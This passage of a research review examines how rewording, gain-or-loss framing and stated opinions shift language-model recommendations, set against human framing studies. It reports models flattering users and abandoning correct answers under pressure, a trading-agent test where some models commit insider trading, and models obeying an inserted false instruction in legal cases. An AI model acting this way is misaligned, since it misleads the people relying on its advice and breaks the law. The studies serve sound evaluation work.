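Models that ignored these phrases would also have had a low flip rate. As a control, the team therefore reversed the meaning of the phrases, so that a patient who had preferred treatment A now preferred treatment B. The flip rate rose to 23%, so the models responded to what the phrases meant. A rate well below 100% is expected, because the rest of the case may still favour the original choice.

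A p-value of 0.58 doesn't prove that rewording has no effect. The test compares ranks, so it could miss an effect concentrated in a few cases that flip often. On the other hand, the 3% baseline may be too low, because the team appears to have calculated it from the same runs it used to identify each model's usual choice. If a model chose each option half the time, ten runs would show an average flip rate of about 34%, while a paraphrase that produced the same even split would show 50%. The real effect of rewording is therefore probably between 0 and 6 percentage points.

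The rewording test also allowed only two answers, so it couldn't record a change to "uncertain". This may not matter much for these cases. In a separate test, Chandak and colleagues dropped the instruction to choose an option, and ten models still recommended one of the two in about 99% of responses.

Replacing the model had a clearer effect. GPT-5.6 Sol's usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 cases.

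Li and colleagues reworded whole scenes instead of single phrases in the test of whether a model deals first with a person or animal at little risk or with an object about to be damaged. Across 262 matched scenes, rewording had no clear effect on the overall results of any of the four models they checked. The largest change was in Jev 1.13, a model that returns a choice instead of free text. It put the person or animal first in 78.6% of responses to the original scenes and 73.0% of responses to the reworded ones. But the 95% interval for that change runs from a fall of 22 percentage points to a rise of 10, so the check could easily have missed a sizeable effect.

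The team also counted the scenes in which at least one of four runs put the person or animal first. Rewording lowered this share from 36.6% to 30.9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 38.5% to 33.2% for Kimi K3, and left it at 40.1% for GLM 5.3 Flash. None of these changes was statistically significant either.

Each of these three models gave both answers across four runs of the original wording in more than a third of the full set of scenes, so the totals could stay similar even if the answers for individual scenes changed.

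### Gains, losses and "uncertain"

Framing a probability as a gain or a loss has a much larger effect than these paraphrases. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built FrameBench-HPS, a benchmark of 240 scenarios divided equally among healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. GPT-5 drafted the scenarios, and people selected and edited them.

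Each scenario appears with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of success. Each chance appears in three forms, which makes 2,880 prompts. In one scenario, someone is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup:

- The neutral form gives the estimated probability of a positive outcome as 60%.
- The gain form gives a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome.
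- The loss form gives a 40% chance that it will not.

Every prompt then includes the question "What should I do?" Two annotators checked that the gain and loss versions of every scenario described the same decision with matching probabilities. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" at a temperature of 0 and rated the risk from 1 to 5.

The recommendation differed between the gain and loss forms in 2,153 of 6,644 complete groups, or 32.4%. It reversed between "yes" and "no" in only 42 groups, or 0.63%. In the other 98% of changes, one of the two answers was "uncertain". The most common change, in 1,301 groups, was from "uncertain" in the gain form to "no" in the loss form. Another 681 groups went from "yes" to "uncertain". So at least 92% of the changes made the advice more negative when the prompt mentioned failure.

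An auditor who counts only reversals would conclude that these models are almost perfectly stable, and would miss shifts between "uncertain" and a definite answer. In the invented rent case, suppose one briefing reports a 60% chance that extending the scheme will save the council money, and another gives the same odds as a 40% chance that it won't. If the model answers "uncertain" to the first and "no" to the second, one committee hears that the evidence is balanced and the other that it should end the scheme.

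| Model | Recommendation changed | Reversed between yes and no |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% |

GPT-4o-mini raises the average considerably. The other six models average about 27%, which is still more than a quarter of the groups.

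The loss form also raised the models' risk ratings by 0.29 points on average. The increase was only 0.11 points when the chance of success was 80% but 0.54 points when it was 20%, possibly because the loss form then states a large number, an 80% chance of failure. Three annotators who didn't know which form had produced which answer rated the risk conveyed on a five-point scale, giving an average of 3.24 to answers to the gain form and 3.51 to answers to the loss form. They also found the answers to the loss form more directive.

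Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the effect depended on their fixed templates. They rewrote 32 scenarios in conversational language and ran each prompt three times with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two runs of the same prompt disagreed 7.1% of the time, while a gain-framed run and a loss-framed run disagreed 34.3% of the time. The difference of about 27 percentage points is far too large to attribute to variation between repeat runs.

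The conversational rewrite barely changed the average size of the framing effect. Recommendations differed between matched gain and loss runs in 36.8% of cases with the templates and 34.2% with the rewrites, and the two rates were not significantly different statistically. The models may still have given different advice in the two styles, since a model could answer "yes" to a template and "uncertain" to its conversational version while the framing effect stayed the same size. To measure paraphrase sensitivity, the team would have had to compare answers across the two styles while keeping the gain or loss framing the same.

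The scenarios also give the model very little information. In the legal example, someone is considering a settlement in a workplace dispute, but the prompt doesn't say what the settlement offers or what would happen without it. "Uncertain" is a sensible answer however the question is worded, and a small change in wording may be enough to turn it into "no". A briefing that sets out costs and alternatives might make the advice more consistent, but the study didn't test this. Zhang and colleagues did find that stating both probabilities in every prompt removed most of the effect.

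### Values, time and vividness

*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of framing with plain paraphrases. The model chooses between two options in each scenario, and the scenarios cover moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles.

Value-tinted narration retells the scenario to draw attention to a particular value. Time framing describes one option's consequences as immediate and the other's as distant. Vivid framing describes one option as an action scene, so that "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

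The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, all small models from 2023 or 2024. Each model answered each version ten times, and the team compared the majority answers. The table shows how often the majority answer changed, averaged over the three models. The first figure in each cell is for the framing and the second for a plain paraphrase.

| Framing | All scenarios | Supreme Court cases | Medical triage |
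|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 41% against 20% | 44% against 21% | 50% against 30% |
| Time | 30% against 20% | 25% against 20% | 63% against 26% |
| Vividness | 13% against 15% | 9% against 11% | 20% against 19% |

Overall, value-tinted narration therefore changed decisions 21 points more often than paraphrasing did, while vividness changed them no more often than paraphrasing. Without the paraphrase baseline, the 13% for vividness would have looked like evidence that dramatic language changes decisions.

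Part of the 21-point gap comes from the study's design. Hwang and colleagues first recorded which option the model preferred, then wrote the framing to favour the other one. A plain paraphrase isn't written to favour either option, so it may strengthen the model's first choice as easily as weaken it, and only weakening can cause a flip. The comparison is still relevant to public decisions, because people who write briefings often have a preference too. But it shows the effect of deliberate framing, not how much advice varies between officers who have no preference.

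Some of the framings may also have changed the facts. In the paper's example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes either "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate". The second version no longer says that the ideology is harmful, so a different decision about the post would be reasonable. An AI judge scored how well the framed texts kept the original facts. Value-tinted narration averaged 4.4 out of 5, compared with 4.9 for the other two.

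The triage result for time framing has a similar problem. Triage means deciding who needs treatment first. If one option's consequences arrive "immediately" and the other's "in the long run", the wording apparently adds information about urgency, so the model may be right to change its choice.

The value-tinted effect extends beyond the three small models. GPT-4o-mini changed its decision in 30.5% of value-tinted scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 40.6%, though the team had no paraphrase baseline for either. The paper also reports flip rates of 85% to 87% for Llama 3.1 70B under all three framings, including vividness. Random answers would produce a flip rate of only 50%, so these figures may reflect a fault in the test and are a poor guide to the effect of model size.

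### Insider trading under 36 formulations

The largest effects appear in Aithos' *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, which tested whether models would break the law to save a company. The model plays a trading agent at a firm close to bankruptcy. It receives a tip about a coming merger, along with a reminder that management disapproves of insider trading, and must decide whether to buy the shares. Scheurer and colleagues published the original scenario in 2024.

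Aithos wrote 36 formulations and ran each one 300 times on each of seven models. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 never traded on the tip. Llama 3.3 70B's violation rate differed by 88.7 percentage points between its highest and lowest formulations. With this many formulations and runs, chance alone would produce an average gap of at most about 12 points. DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 235B also varied widely.

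Even the name of the trading firm had a large effect on Llama:

| Firm's name | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% |
| WhiteStone Inc | 77.3% |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% |
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% |

Changing the firm's name changes a fact, so it is not a paraphrase. But the law on insider trading doesn't depend on the firm's name, so the 45-point spread still shows a serious fault in the model. It doesn't measure how the model responds to rewording the same facts. In the invented rent case, the equivalent would be advice that depended on whether the largest landlord was called Phoenix Homes or Meridian Homes.

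Aithos's category for sentence structure and wording also includes small numerical changes, which may be relevant to the decision, so its results don't isolate the effect of wording. One of the full rewrites increases the loss on the shares from 7% to 8%, which probably shouldn't affect the decision. But it also replaces a "surprise merger announcement" with news that the company will announce an acquisition "tomorrow". That makes the tip more urgent and arguably changes the trade, because shares in an acquiring company often fall.

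Formatting changes come closest to a pure test of paraphrase sensitivity, and they had a statistically significant effect on all four models that broke the law. Aithos found that changes to the scenario's overall wording tended to have a larger effect than other types of change. The 88.7-point figure covers every type of change, so it is best read as the range of behaviour one scenario can produce rather than as a rate of paraphrase sensitivity.

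The three models that never broke the law may be robust, or the temptation may have been too weak to test them. Aithos warns that refusing every time in this scenario doesn't show that a model is robust in general. A model that would always refuse insider trading could still give inconsistent advice about a rent subsidy, where neither option is forbidden.

### Questions of legal interpretation

American courts often ask how an ordinary speaker would understand a legal text, and some federal judges and scholars have put this question to language models. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports that slight changes to the format of such a question could lead models to very different conclusions. The models' answers also correlated at most moderately with people's answers to similar questions.

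The paper points out that a party with an interest in the outcome could exploit this. A lawyer could try several versions of a question and show the court only the one that gave the most favourable answer. A council officer could do something similar without being dishonest. Suppose the invented rent scheme covers "households" and the officer asks the chatbot whether a lodger belongs to one. If the officer doubts the first answer, they may rephrase the question until the chatbot gives the answer they expected.

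*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) reports figures for a different legal task, deciding human rights cases. Rewording the question while keeping the facts and the cited legal authority the same changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts, depending on the model. Changing the authority changed 31.0% to 58.6% of verdicts. As in the clinical study, changes in content mattered more than changes in wording.

The rates for paraphrases are higher than in the clinical study, but they come from only about 30 cases per model. With so few cases, an observed rate of 14% is compatible with a true rate between about 5% and 31%. The paper also tested the effect of adding a false registry note to the facts of the case, with an instruction to find a violation. Each of the five models followed the instruction in at least 73% of cases. Inserted instructions may therefore be a bigger problem than paraphrase for a council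 that lets applicants submit text for a model to read.

### What explains the differences?

The baselines in these studies measure different things, so only comparisons within a row of the table are reliable. For Aithos, the baseline is the average gap that chance alone could produce.

| Study | What changed | Baseline or comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandak and colleagues | Words of value-laden phrases | 3% flips on repeat runs | Below 9% flips |
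| Chandak and colleagues | Meaning of those phrases | 3% flips on repeat runs | 23% flips |
| Li and colleagues | Words of the whole scene | Responses to the original scene | −5.6 to +2.1 points, none significant |
| *Cited but Not Consulted* | Words of the legal question | 31.0% to 58.6% flips with a different authority | 13.8% to 23.3% flips |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gain or loss form, conversational test | 7.1% disagreement within a form | 34.3% disagreement between forms |
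| Hwang and colleagues | Values emphasised | 20% flips with plain paraphrase | 41% flips |
| Hwang and colleagues | Vividness | 15% flips with plain paraphrase | 13% flips |
| Aithos | Firm's name, Llama 3.3 | About 6 points | 45-point spread |
| Aithos | All 36 formulations, Llama 3.3 | About 12 points | 88.7-point spread |

The effect of rewording depends largely on what changes. It tends to be small when only the words change, and larger when the new version draws attention to failure or to a particular value. Earlier medical tests also suggest this. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) summarises work by Bolton and colleagues in which paraphrasing clinical questions lowered performance only slightly. Adding distracting sentences lowered scores by 20% for Llama 2 7B and 38% for Mistral, with smaller drops for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

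In Alkaeed's own tests of older models, reordering sentences did more damage than replacing words. But the method for replacing words turned "auscultation" (listening to the body) into "stethoscope", so some of the reworded questions may no longer have made sense.

Differences in temperature between the studies may exaggerate the contrast between paraphrase and framing. Zhang and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0, which can raise excess disagreement, while Chandak and colleagues used a temperature of 1. Testing both kinds of change on the same cases at the same temperature would show how much of the gap comes from temperature.

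Newer models appear less sensitive to rewording, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because the tests differed. The newest models were mostly tested on plain paraphrases, while the small older models were tested on Hwang and colleagues' deliberate framings. FrameBench-HPS allows a better comparison because all seven models answered the same prompts. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest, was by far the most sensitive, but GPT-5 was slightly more sensitive than the earlier and smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The Syntactic Framing Fragility audit also found large differences between models of similar age.

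The same change in score affects a model's recommendations more when the options' scores are close. Suppose a rewording in the invented rent case lowers the score of "extend" by half a point relative to "end", at a temperature of 1. If the model had recommended "extend" 50% of the time, the rate would fall to 38%, whereas a rate of 95% would fall only to 92%.

Hwang and colleagues' data partly support this explanation. In the value-tinted test, plain paraphrases changed 18.0% of Llama 3.1 8B's majority answers. More than three quarters of those flips came with a shift of less than 15 percentage points in how often the model chose each option, so the model must have been close to a tie. But most of Mistral's and Qwen's flips came with larger shifts, so a paraphrase could change their answers without a near-tie.

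To judge how close a model's decision is, an auditor can run the officer's original question about ten times at a temperature of 1, since a temperature of 0 can hide how slight a preference is. If the model recommends "extend" in only six of the ten runs, wording the question with "extend" or "keep going" could easily decide which recommendation the committee is more likely to see. An auditor can't judge this by how much people disagree about the decision. Chandak and colleagues' models usually repeated the same recommendation even in cases that divided doctors, and their variation had almost no correlation with the doctors' disagreement.

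## Why does a model's answer depend on wording?

A model uses every word of a prompt to score its possible answers, so rewording the prompt nearly always changes the scores at least a little. The recommendation changes only if the scores were already close or the shift is large. Some wordings also shift the scores in a predictable direction because they suggest what the person asking already believes.

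### Close and clear cases

If a rewording in the invented rent case lowers the score of "extend" by one point relative to "end", how much less likely "extend" becomes at a temperature of 1 depends on how far ahead it was.

| Case | Lead of "extend" before | Rate of "extend" before | Lead after | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.4 points | 60% | −0.6 points | 35% |
| Clear | 3 points | 95% | 2 points | 88% |

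In the close case, "end" becomes the more likely answer, so at a temperature of 0 the recommendation would flip every time. The excess disagreement is 6 percentage points in that case and half a point in the clear case, where few officers would notice the change.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen*, measured how well this gap predicts flips. They gave a fine-tuned version of MedGemma 861 yes/no questions about chest X-rays, with about five paraphrases of each. For 114 of the questions, at least one paraphrase changed the answer. When a question that flipped was paired with one that didn't, the flipped question had the smaller gap between "yes" and "no" about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was almost the same for a second set of X-rays and for a different model.

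This is the best supported explanation, partly because it is almost a matter of arithmetic. Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that a small gap should be easier to cross, and their contribution is to measure how strong the link is. It is less clear what the gap would be for a page of advice on rents, where the model doesn't choose between two single words.

The account also doesn't explain why a rewording shifts the scores by one point rather than four. A four-point shift would reverse the decision even in the clear case.

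### Distance between paraphrases inside the model

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain the size of the shift. A model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the points for two paraphrases, and $\pi(y\mid h)$ the probability of the next token $y$. If the points are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the change in log probability as slope times distance:

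$$\log\pi(y\mid h_1)-\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\approx\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\cdot(h_1-h_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla_h$ describes how steeply the log probability changes as the point moves. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side can't be larger than the length of the gradient times the distance between the points:

$$\lVert\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\rVert\cdot\lVert h_1-h_0\rVert.$$

For example, if the gradient has length 0.5 and the distance is 2, the log probability can change by at most 1, so the probability can rise or fall by a factor of up to 2.7. At a distance of 0.2, the probability can change by only about 10%. A model that placed paraphrases close together would therefore have to give them nearly the same answer.

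Liu and Chu found that language models don't draw different wordings of the same question together. They tested 11 small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.2 3B, mainly on multiple-choice questions in 12 templates such as "Please answer the following question". In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between templates grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of the two still rose. An image classifier they trained for comparison mostly drew pictures of the same class together, at least until its final stage. Within each family of language models, those with a higher average bound tended to score higher on prompt sensitivity.

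The theory is weaker than the formula suggests. Even when the bound is high, the answer may barely change, because two paraphrases can be far apart in ways that don't affect it, such as formality. The approximation is also accurate only for small distances, so it is least reliable in the late layers, where the distance is largest.

The distances also can't be compared directly with those in the image classifier, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's points to a length of 1. No two of those points could be more than 2 apart, and a distance of 70 is possible only without that scaling. The numbers in a language model's hidden states usually grow from layer to layer, which would increase the distance between any two prompts. Checking whether paraphrases end up closer together than questions with different meanings would be more informative.

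Liu and Chu also overwrote one prompt's hidden state with that of its paraphrase partway through the calculation. For Qwen1.5 4B on school science questions, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 without this intervention, a factor of about 12. It fell to 1.66 when they intervened a quarter of the way through the layers, and to 0.73, a factor of about 2, at three quarters. Some reduction was inevitable, because copying one prompt's state into the other makes the remaining calculations more alike. The experiment confirms that the effect of wording passes through these states, but it can't distinguish the effect of the distance between them from the effect of what they contain.

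In most of the models, typing errors moved the hidden state furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and then by synonyms. An officer's typos may therefore matter more than the choice between "extend" and "prolong". The paper's main text says that reordering words has a larger effect than replacing them, but an appendix says the opposite.

### Where researchers can undo the change

Huang and colleagues, who reworded statements from voting advice websites, also looked for the place inside the model where a change of stance could be reversed. They used activation patching, a form of causal tracing:

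1. They ran the model on the original statement and saved the intermediate results, or activations, from each layer.
2. They ran it on the reworded statement, which produced a different rating.
3. They repeated the second run but replaced one activation with the saved one, at the last position in the prompt, just before the model gives its rating.
4. They calculated how much of the difference between the ratings had disappeared.

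If the original statement scored 6, the reworded one 3 and the patched run 5, the patch would have removed two thirds of the difference.

Replacing the full output of a layer in the middle or later part of the model restored the original ratings best. Replacing the output of only part of a layer restored them much less. This is roughly what one would expect from the design, because a layer's full output contains everything the model has computed so far at that position. In the early layers, little information from the rest of the statement has reached the last position, so a patch there can't restore much.

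For the two larger models, Huang and colleagues patched only statements whose meaning they had reversed, and only where the model had correctly reversed its rating. Those results show how a model processes a real change in meaning. The evidence on plain paraphrases comes from the two smallest models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, where the pattern was similar. So once a rewording has shifted a model's stance, later layers seem to pass the shift on in much the same way as they would a change in meaning. The method shows where a patch is enough to reverse the shift, but not where the shift began.

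### What the wording suggests about the asker

Wording can also reveal what the asker thinks. If an officer types "I'm convinced the council should end the rent scheme", the model receives an opinion along with the request. It may then favour agreement and praise over critical engagement, a tendency called sycophancy. Training probably contributes to this, because developers train models towards answers that people rate highly, and people may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Shapira and colleagues showed formally in 2026 that such training can amplify sycophancy.

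*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, isolated the effect of stating an opinion instead of asking a question. It started with 40 debatable yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. The researchers turned each question into ten assertions, five for and five against. Each set of five had one plain statement, plus a belief and a conviction that were each attributed once to "I" and once to "the user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered all 440 questions and assertions ten times. Two AI judges scored every answer from 0 to 15 for excessive agreement, flattery, avoiding disagreement, siding with the user's preferences and seeking validation.

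Questions produced sycophancy scores close to zero, and assertions produced clearly higher ones. Among the assertions, scores rose from statements to beliefs to convictions, with most of the increase between statements and beliefs. "I believe" also produced higher scores than "the user believes". GPT-4o was the most sycophantic of the three models and GPT-5 the least.

The direction of the effect is well supported, because the prompts matched in content and the team controlled for answer length. Its size is harder to judge. The paper reports a difference of 24 percentage points between questions and assertions, which would be 3.6 points on the 15-point scale, yet the median score was only 1. The scale also favours questions, since a model can hardly agree too much with someone who hasn't expressed a view, but the comparison between statements, beliefs and convictions avoids this problem.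 The scores don't measure whether the advice itself changed, and the topics didn't include public policy.

*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) defines a test for whether a model changes its answer to match a user's stated preference. The researcher first finds the stance the model consistently takes on a neutral question, then asks again while stating the opposite preference and adding no argument or relevant fact. The paper counts every reversal toward that preference as sycophancy, which goes too far for everyday advice, since someone's dislike of running is a good reason to recommend swimming.

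### When is it reasonable to adapt?

A preference should change the advice if the decision properly depends on it. If the council has formally decided to put new homes first, a model given that information may reasonably recommend ending the rent scheme, as long as its answer makes clear that the recommendation depends on that priority. An officer's private opinion may justify a fuller reply to the officer's concerns, but it should not change the recommendation, because it has no bearing on how many evictions the scheme prevents. If the model repeats the officer's view as a recommendation, the committee may mistake it for independent support.

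An assertion can also contain a fact or a correction, and then a model that never changes its answer is no better than one that always does. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) separated changes for the worse from changes for the better, using 600 multiple-choice questions and ten models. After each answer, a follow-up message suggested a wrong option if the model had been right, and the right option if it had been wrong. Subtracting the first rate in the table from the second measures how well the model distinguishes good suggestions from bad ones.

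| Model | Gave up a right answer | Accepted a right correction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% | 71.6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% | 52.2 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.9% | 31.6% | 27.7 points |
| SmolLM3 3B | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 35.8% | −14.1 points |

SmolLM3 accepted every suggestion, including the valid corrections. GPT-4o-mini seldom gave up a right answer, but it rejected most of the valid corrections. These are mostly older models, and the pressure came in a second message, not in the wording of the original question. The rent question has no answer key, but an auditor can run the same kind of test on the facts in the briefing. If an officer writes that the scheme costs £1.2 million, the model should point out that the figure in the briefing is £1.8 million.

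### Which cases should an auditor reword?

Rewording is more likely to flip a model's answer in close cases, but a test limited to those cases would miss many of the flips. Sadanandan and Behzadan found a flip rate of 12.1% across all their questions, which fell to 5.7% when they set aside the least certain fifth. That fifth therefore contained about 62% of the questions that flipped, and the other 38% were among the questions with more certain answers.

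A model that answers the same prompt consistently may still change its answer when the wording changes. Riasat's models chose the same genes ten times out of ten but sometimes changed their list when the request changed, which Riasat suggests shows that phrasing can act as a hidden part of the decision. An auditor should therefore also reword a random sample of the cases that look clear, along with any in which the officer's prompt gave an opinion.

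Instability across wordings is also a better guide to a model's uncertainty than its confidence on a single prompt. According to *Mapping from Meaning*, the spread of a model's answers to one wording may not reflect its uncertainty about the question itself. Sampling across paraphrases brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy. If the council has time for only ten runs, it will learn more about how firm the advice is from two runs of each of five wordings than from ten runs of one.

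### Does instability predict error?

Unstable answers are more likely to be wrong, but many are still correct. In the X-ray study, setting aside the least certain fifth of the questions also reduced the error rate on the remaining questions from 8.6% to 3.3%, so that fifth contained about 69% of the errors. But before fine-tuning, MedGemma changed its answer under at least one paraphrase on 74% of the questions while getting 78.7% right, so most of its unstable answers must have been correct on the original wording.

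Stable answers can also be wrong. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested 16 models on eight sets of factual questions while varying the structure of the prompt. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, the models changed their answers to more than half of the questions, although overall accuracy moved by less than half a percentage point. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, the models were about as inaccurate but made mostly the same mistakes whatever the prompt. The study also found that existing methods for detecting false answers mainly detect inconsistent ones, so they tend to miss errors that a model repeats every time. The prompt changes went beyond paraphrase and included changes to the examples, instructions and order of the options.

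An auditor therefore can't use stability as evidence that the advice on the rent scheme is good. If the briefing overstates the number of evictions, that error may lead the model to recommend extension under every wording. If the advice changes with the wording, the model's output gives the committee little reason to prefer one recommendation, though the council could reasonably choose either.

### Why the stated reasons may not help

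A model's explanation may not show an auditor how wording influenced its answer. A model that recommends first and explains afterwards writes its reasons to follow a recommendation it has already made. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the rewording changed the rating before the model could write any explanation. If the model gives its reasons first, the wording may already have affected which reasons it chooses, even if each one is true. In the invented case, the model can defend extending the scheme by citing the cost of evictions and defend ending it by citing the need for new homes, and neither answer has to mention the words "extend" or "keep going".

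This is an inference from how models generate text. To test it, researchers would need to measure how wording affects a set of recommendations and check whether the models' explanations ever acknowledge that effect. Loi's exploratory tests give some reason to doubt such explanations, since the models justified higher and lower ratings with conflicting rules about who was making the argument.

The officer could test whether another wording would have changed the chatbot's advice by entering that wording in a fresh session. This takes no longer than asking the chatbot whether its advice would have changed, and it produces an actual second recommendation. The chatbot's answer to that question would be more generated text, which could also depend on how the officer phrased the question.

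## Are human decision-makers any steadier?

People's choices also change with wording, and officials who judge the same case often disagree with one another. In the few studies that gave the same reworded cases to people and to models, people usually changed their answers less. But most of the models were older, and some of the human comparisons are weaker than they appear.

### Wording effects in people

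The best-known human test is the disease problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. An outbreak threatens to kill 600 people, and participants choose between two programmes. In the gain version, one programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. In the loss version, 400 people die for certain under the first programme, and under the second there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies.

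The two framings describe identical outcomes, but the majority choice reversed between them. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* gives the original results, and *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences* reports the same test in 42 countries. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| | Chose the certain option, gain version | Chose the certain option, loss version | Two people disagree, same version | Two people disagree, different versions |
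|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 72% | 22% | 37.3% | 62.3% |
| 42 countries | 66.2% | 36.5% | 45.6% | 54.4% |

Tversky and Kahneman gave the two versions to different groups, as *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* notes, so they didn't observe anyone changing their mind. Still, if the groups were comparable, at least half of the 1981 participants and at least 30% of those in the 42-country survey would have chosen differently had they read the other version. In that survey, people who read the same version disagreed with each other 46% of the time, and reading different versions added about 9 percentage points.

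DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, found that the framing effect remains when the descriptions leave nothing out. This addresses the objection that the two versions may not tell readers the same thing, because "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400.

Survey researchers have found similar effects from changing a single word or phrase. In 1941, Donald Rugg reported that 62% of Americans thought the United States should not "allow" public speeches against democracy, but only 46% thought it should "forbid" them. In the American General Social Survey in the mid-1980s, about a quarter of respondents said the country spent too little on "welfare", while almost two thirds said so about "assistance to the poor". These two terms are not strict paraphrases, but a council deciding whether to write "rent subsidy" or "help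 with rent" faces a similar choice.

Most of this evidence is about framing or loaded words. It is hard to test whether a person would answer a plain paraphrase the same way, because people remember their first answer. So there is no good human figure to compare with the flip rate Chandak and colleagues found for models, which was below 9% with paraphrases and 3% with repeat runs.

### Disagreement between officials

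Noise audits measure how much professionals differ when they judge identical cases. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to set premiums for the same customers. Two underwriters' premiums typically differed by 55% of their average, so one might quote $9,500 and another $16,700. Executives had expected a difference of about 10%.

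The same person can also be inconsistent, which is the closest human equivalent of repeat-run variation. A 2016 article by Kahneman and three colleagues reports that when software developers estimated how long the same task would take on two separate days, their estimates differed by 71% on average.

The outcome of an American asylum case can depend heavily on which judge hears it. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one immigration judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. The judges heard different cases, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

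These grant rates don't measure sensitivity to wording. A judge who grants 5% of claims might refuse the same applicant however a lawyer phrased the claim. But which judge hears an applicant's claim is as irrelevant to its merits as the wording of a prompt.

### The same cases for people and models

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave 198 students and six models four problems modelled on the disease problem. Without further information, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the options were worded as losses rather than gains. The gap was 19 points among students who opened at most one of seven information cards.

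The two results aren't directly comparable. The models received every topic in both wordings, but the students saw a disease outbreak and a reserve fund described as gains, then a storm and a wildfire described as losses. The students' gap could therefore partly reflect the topics or their order. It is also smaller than the 50- and 30-point gaps in the disease problem, which fall within the models' range.

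More information reduced the gap in most of the models. With four cards, the gap was 4 points for GPT-4.1 but 66 for GPT-4o-mini. Most of the cards counted against the risky option, so they may have pushed the models towards the safe choice under either wording. None of the six models reasoned before answering. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 study of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, which found that conversational models responded to the framing but reasoning models did not.

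In moral dilemmas, people were clearly steadier than the models of the time. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with samples of 285, 474 and 491 people. One test used everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers asked both whether to do something and whether not to do it, which swapped the option that counted as "yes".

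The swap moved people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. The human figure is an average over a group, so individual changes in opposite directions could have offset each other.

The models also favoured inaction more than people did. This could matter in the invented rent case, because "extend the scheme" sounds like a new action and "keep the scheme going" sounds like carrying on as before.

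Both biases seem to come from chatbot training. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed them, but the version without that training and a version trained on data from psychology experiments did not.

Newer models vary widely. In Huang's tests with reasoning switched off, the same kind of swap moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers by 91 points but GPT-5.4-mini's by 1.

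### Were clinicians really unaffected?

*The Medium is the Message*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is often cited as evidence that models respond to style and doctors don't. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered patients' messages in nine ways, including typos, extra spaces, hesitant language and colourful language. They then asked four models, among them GPT-4, whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, or needed a test or referral.

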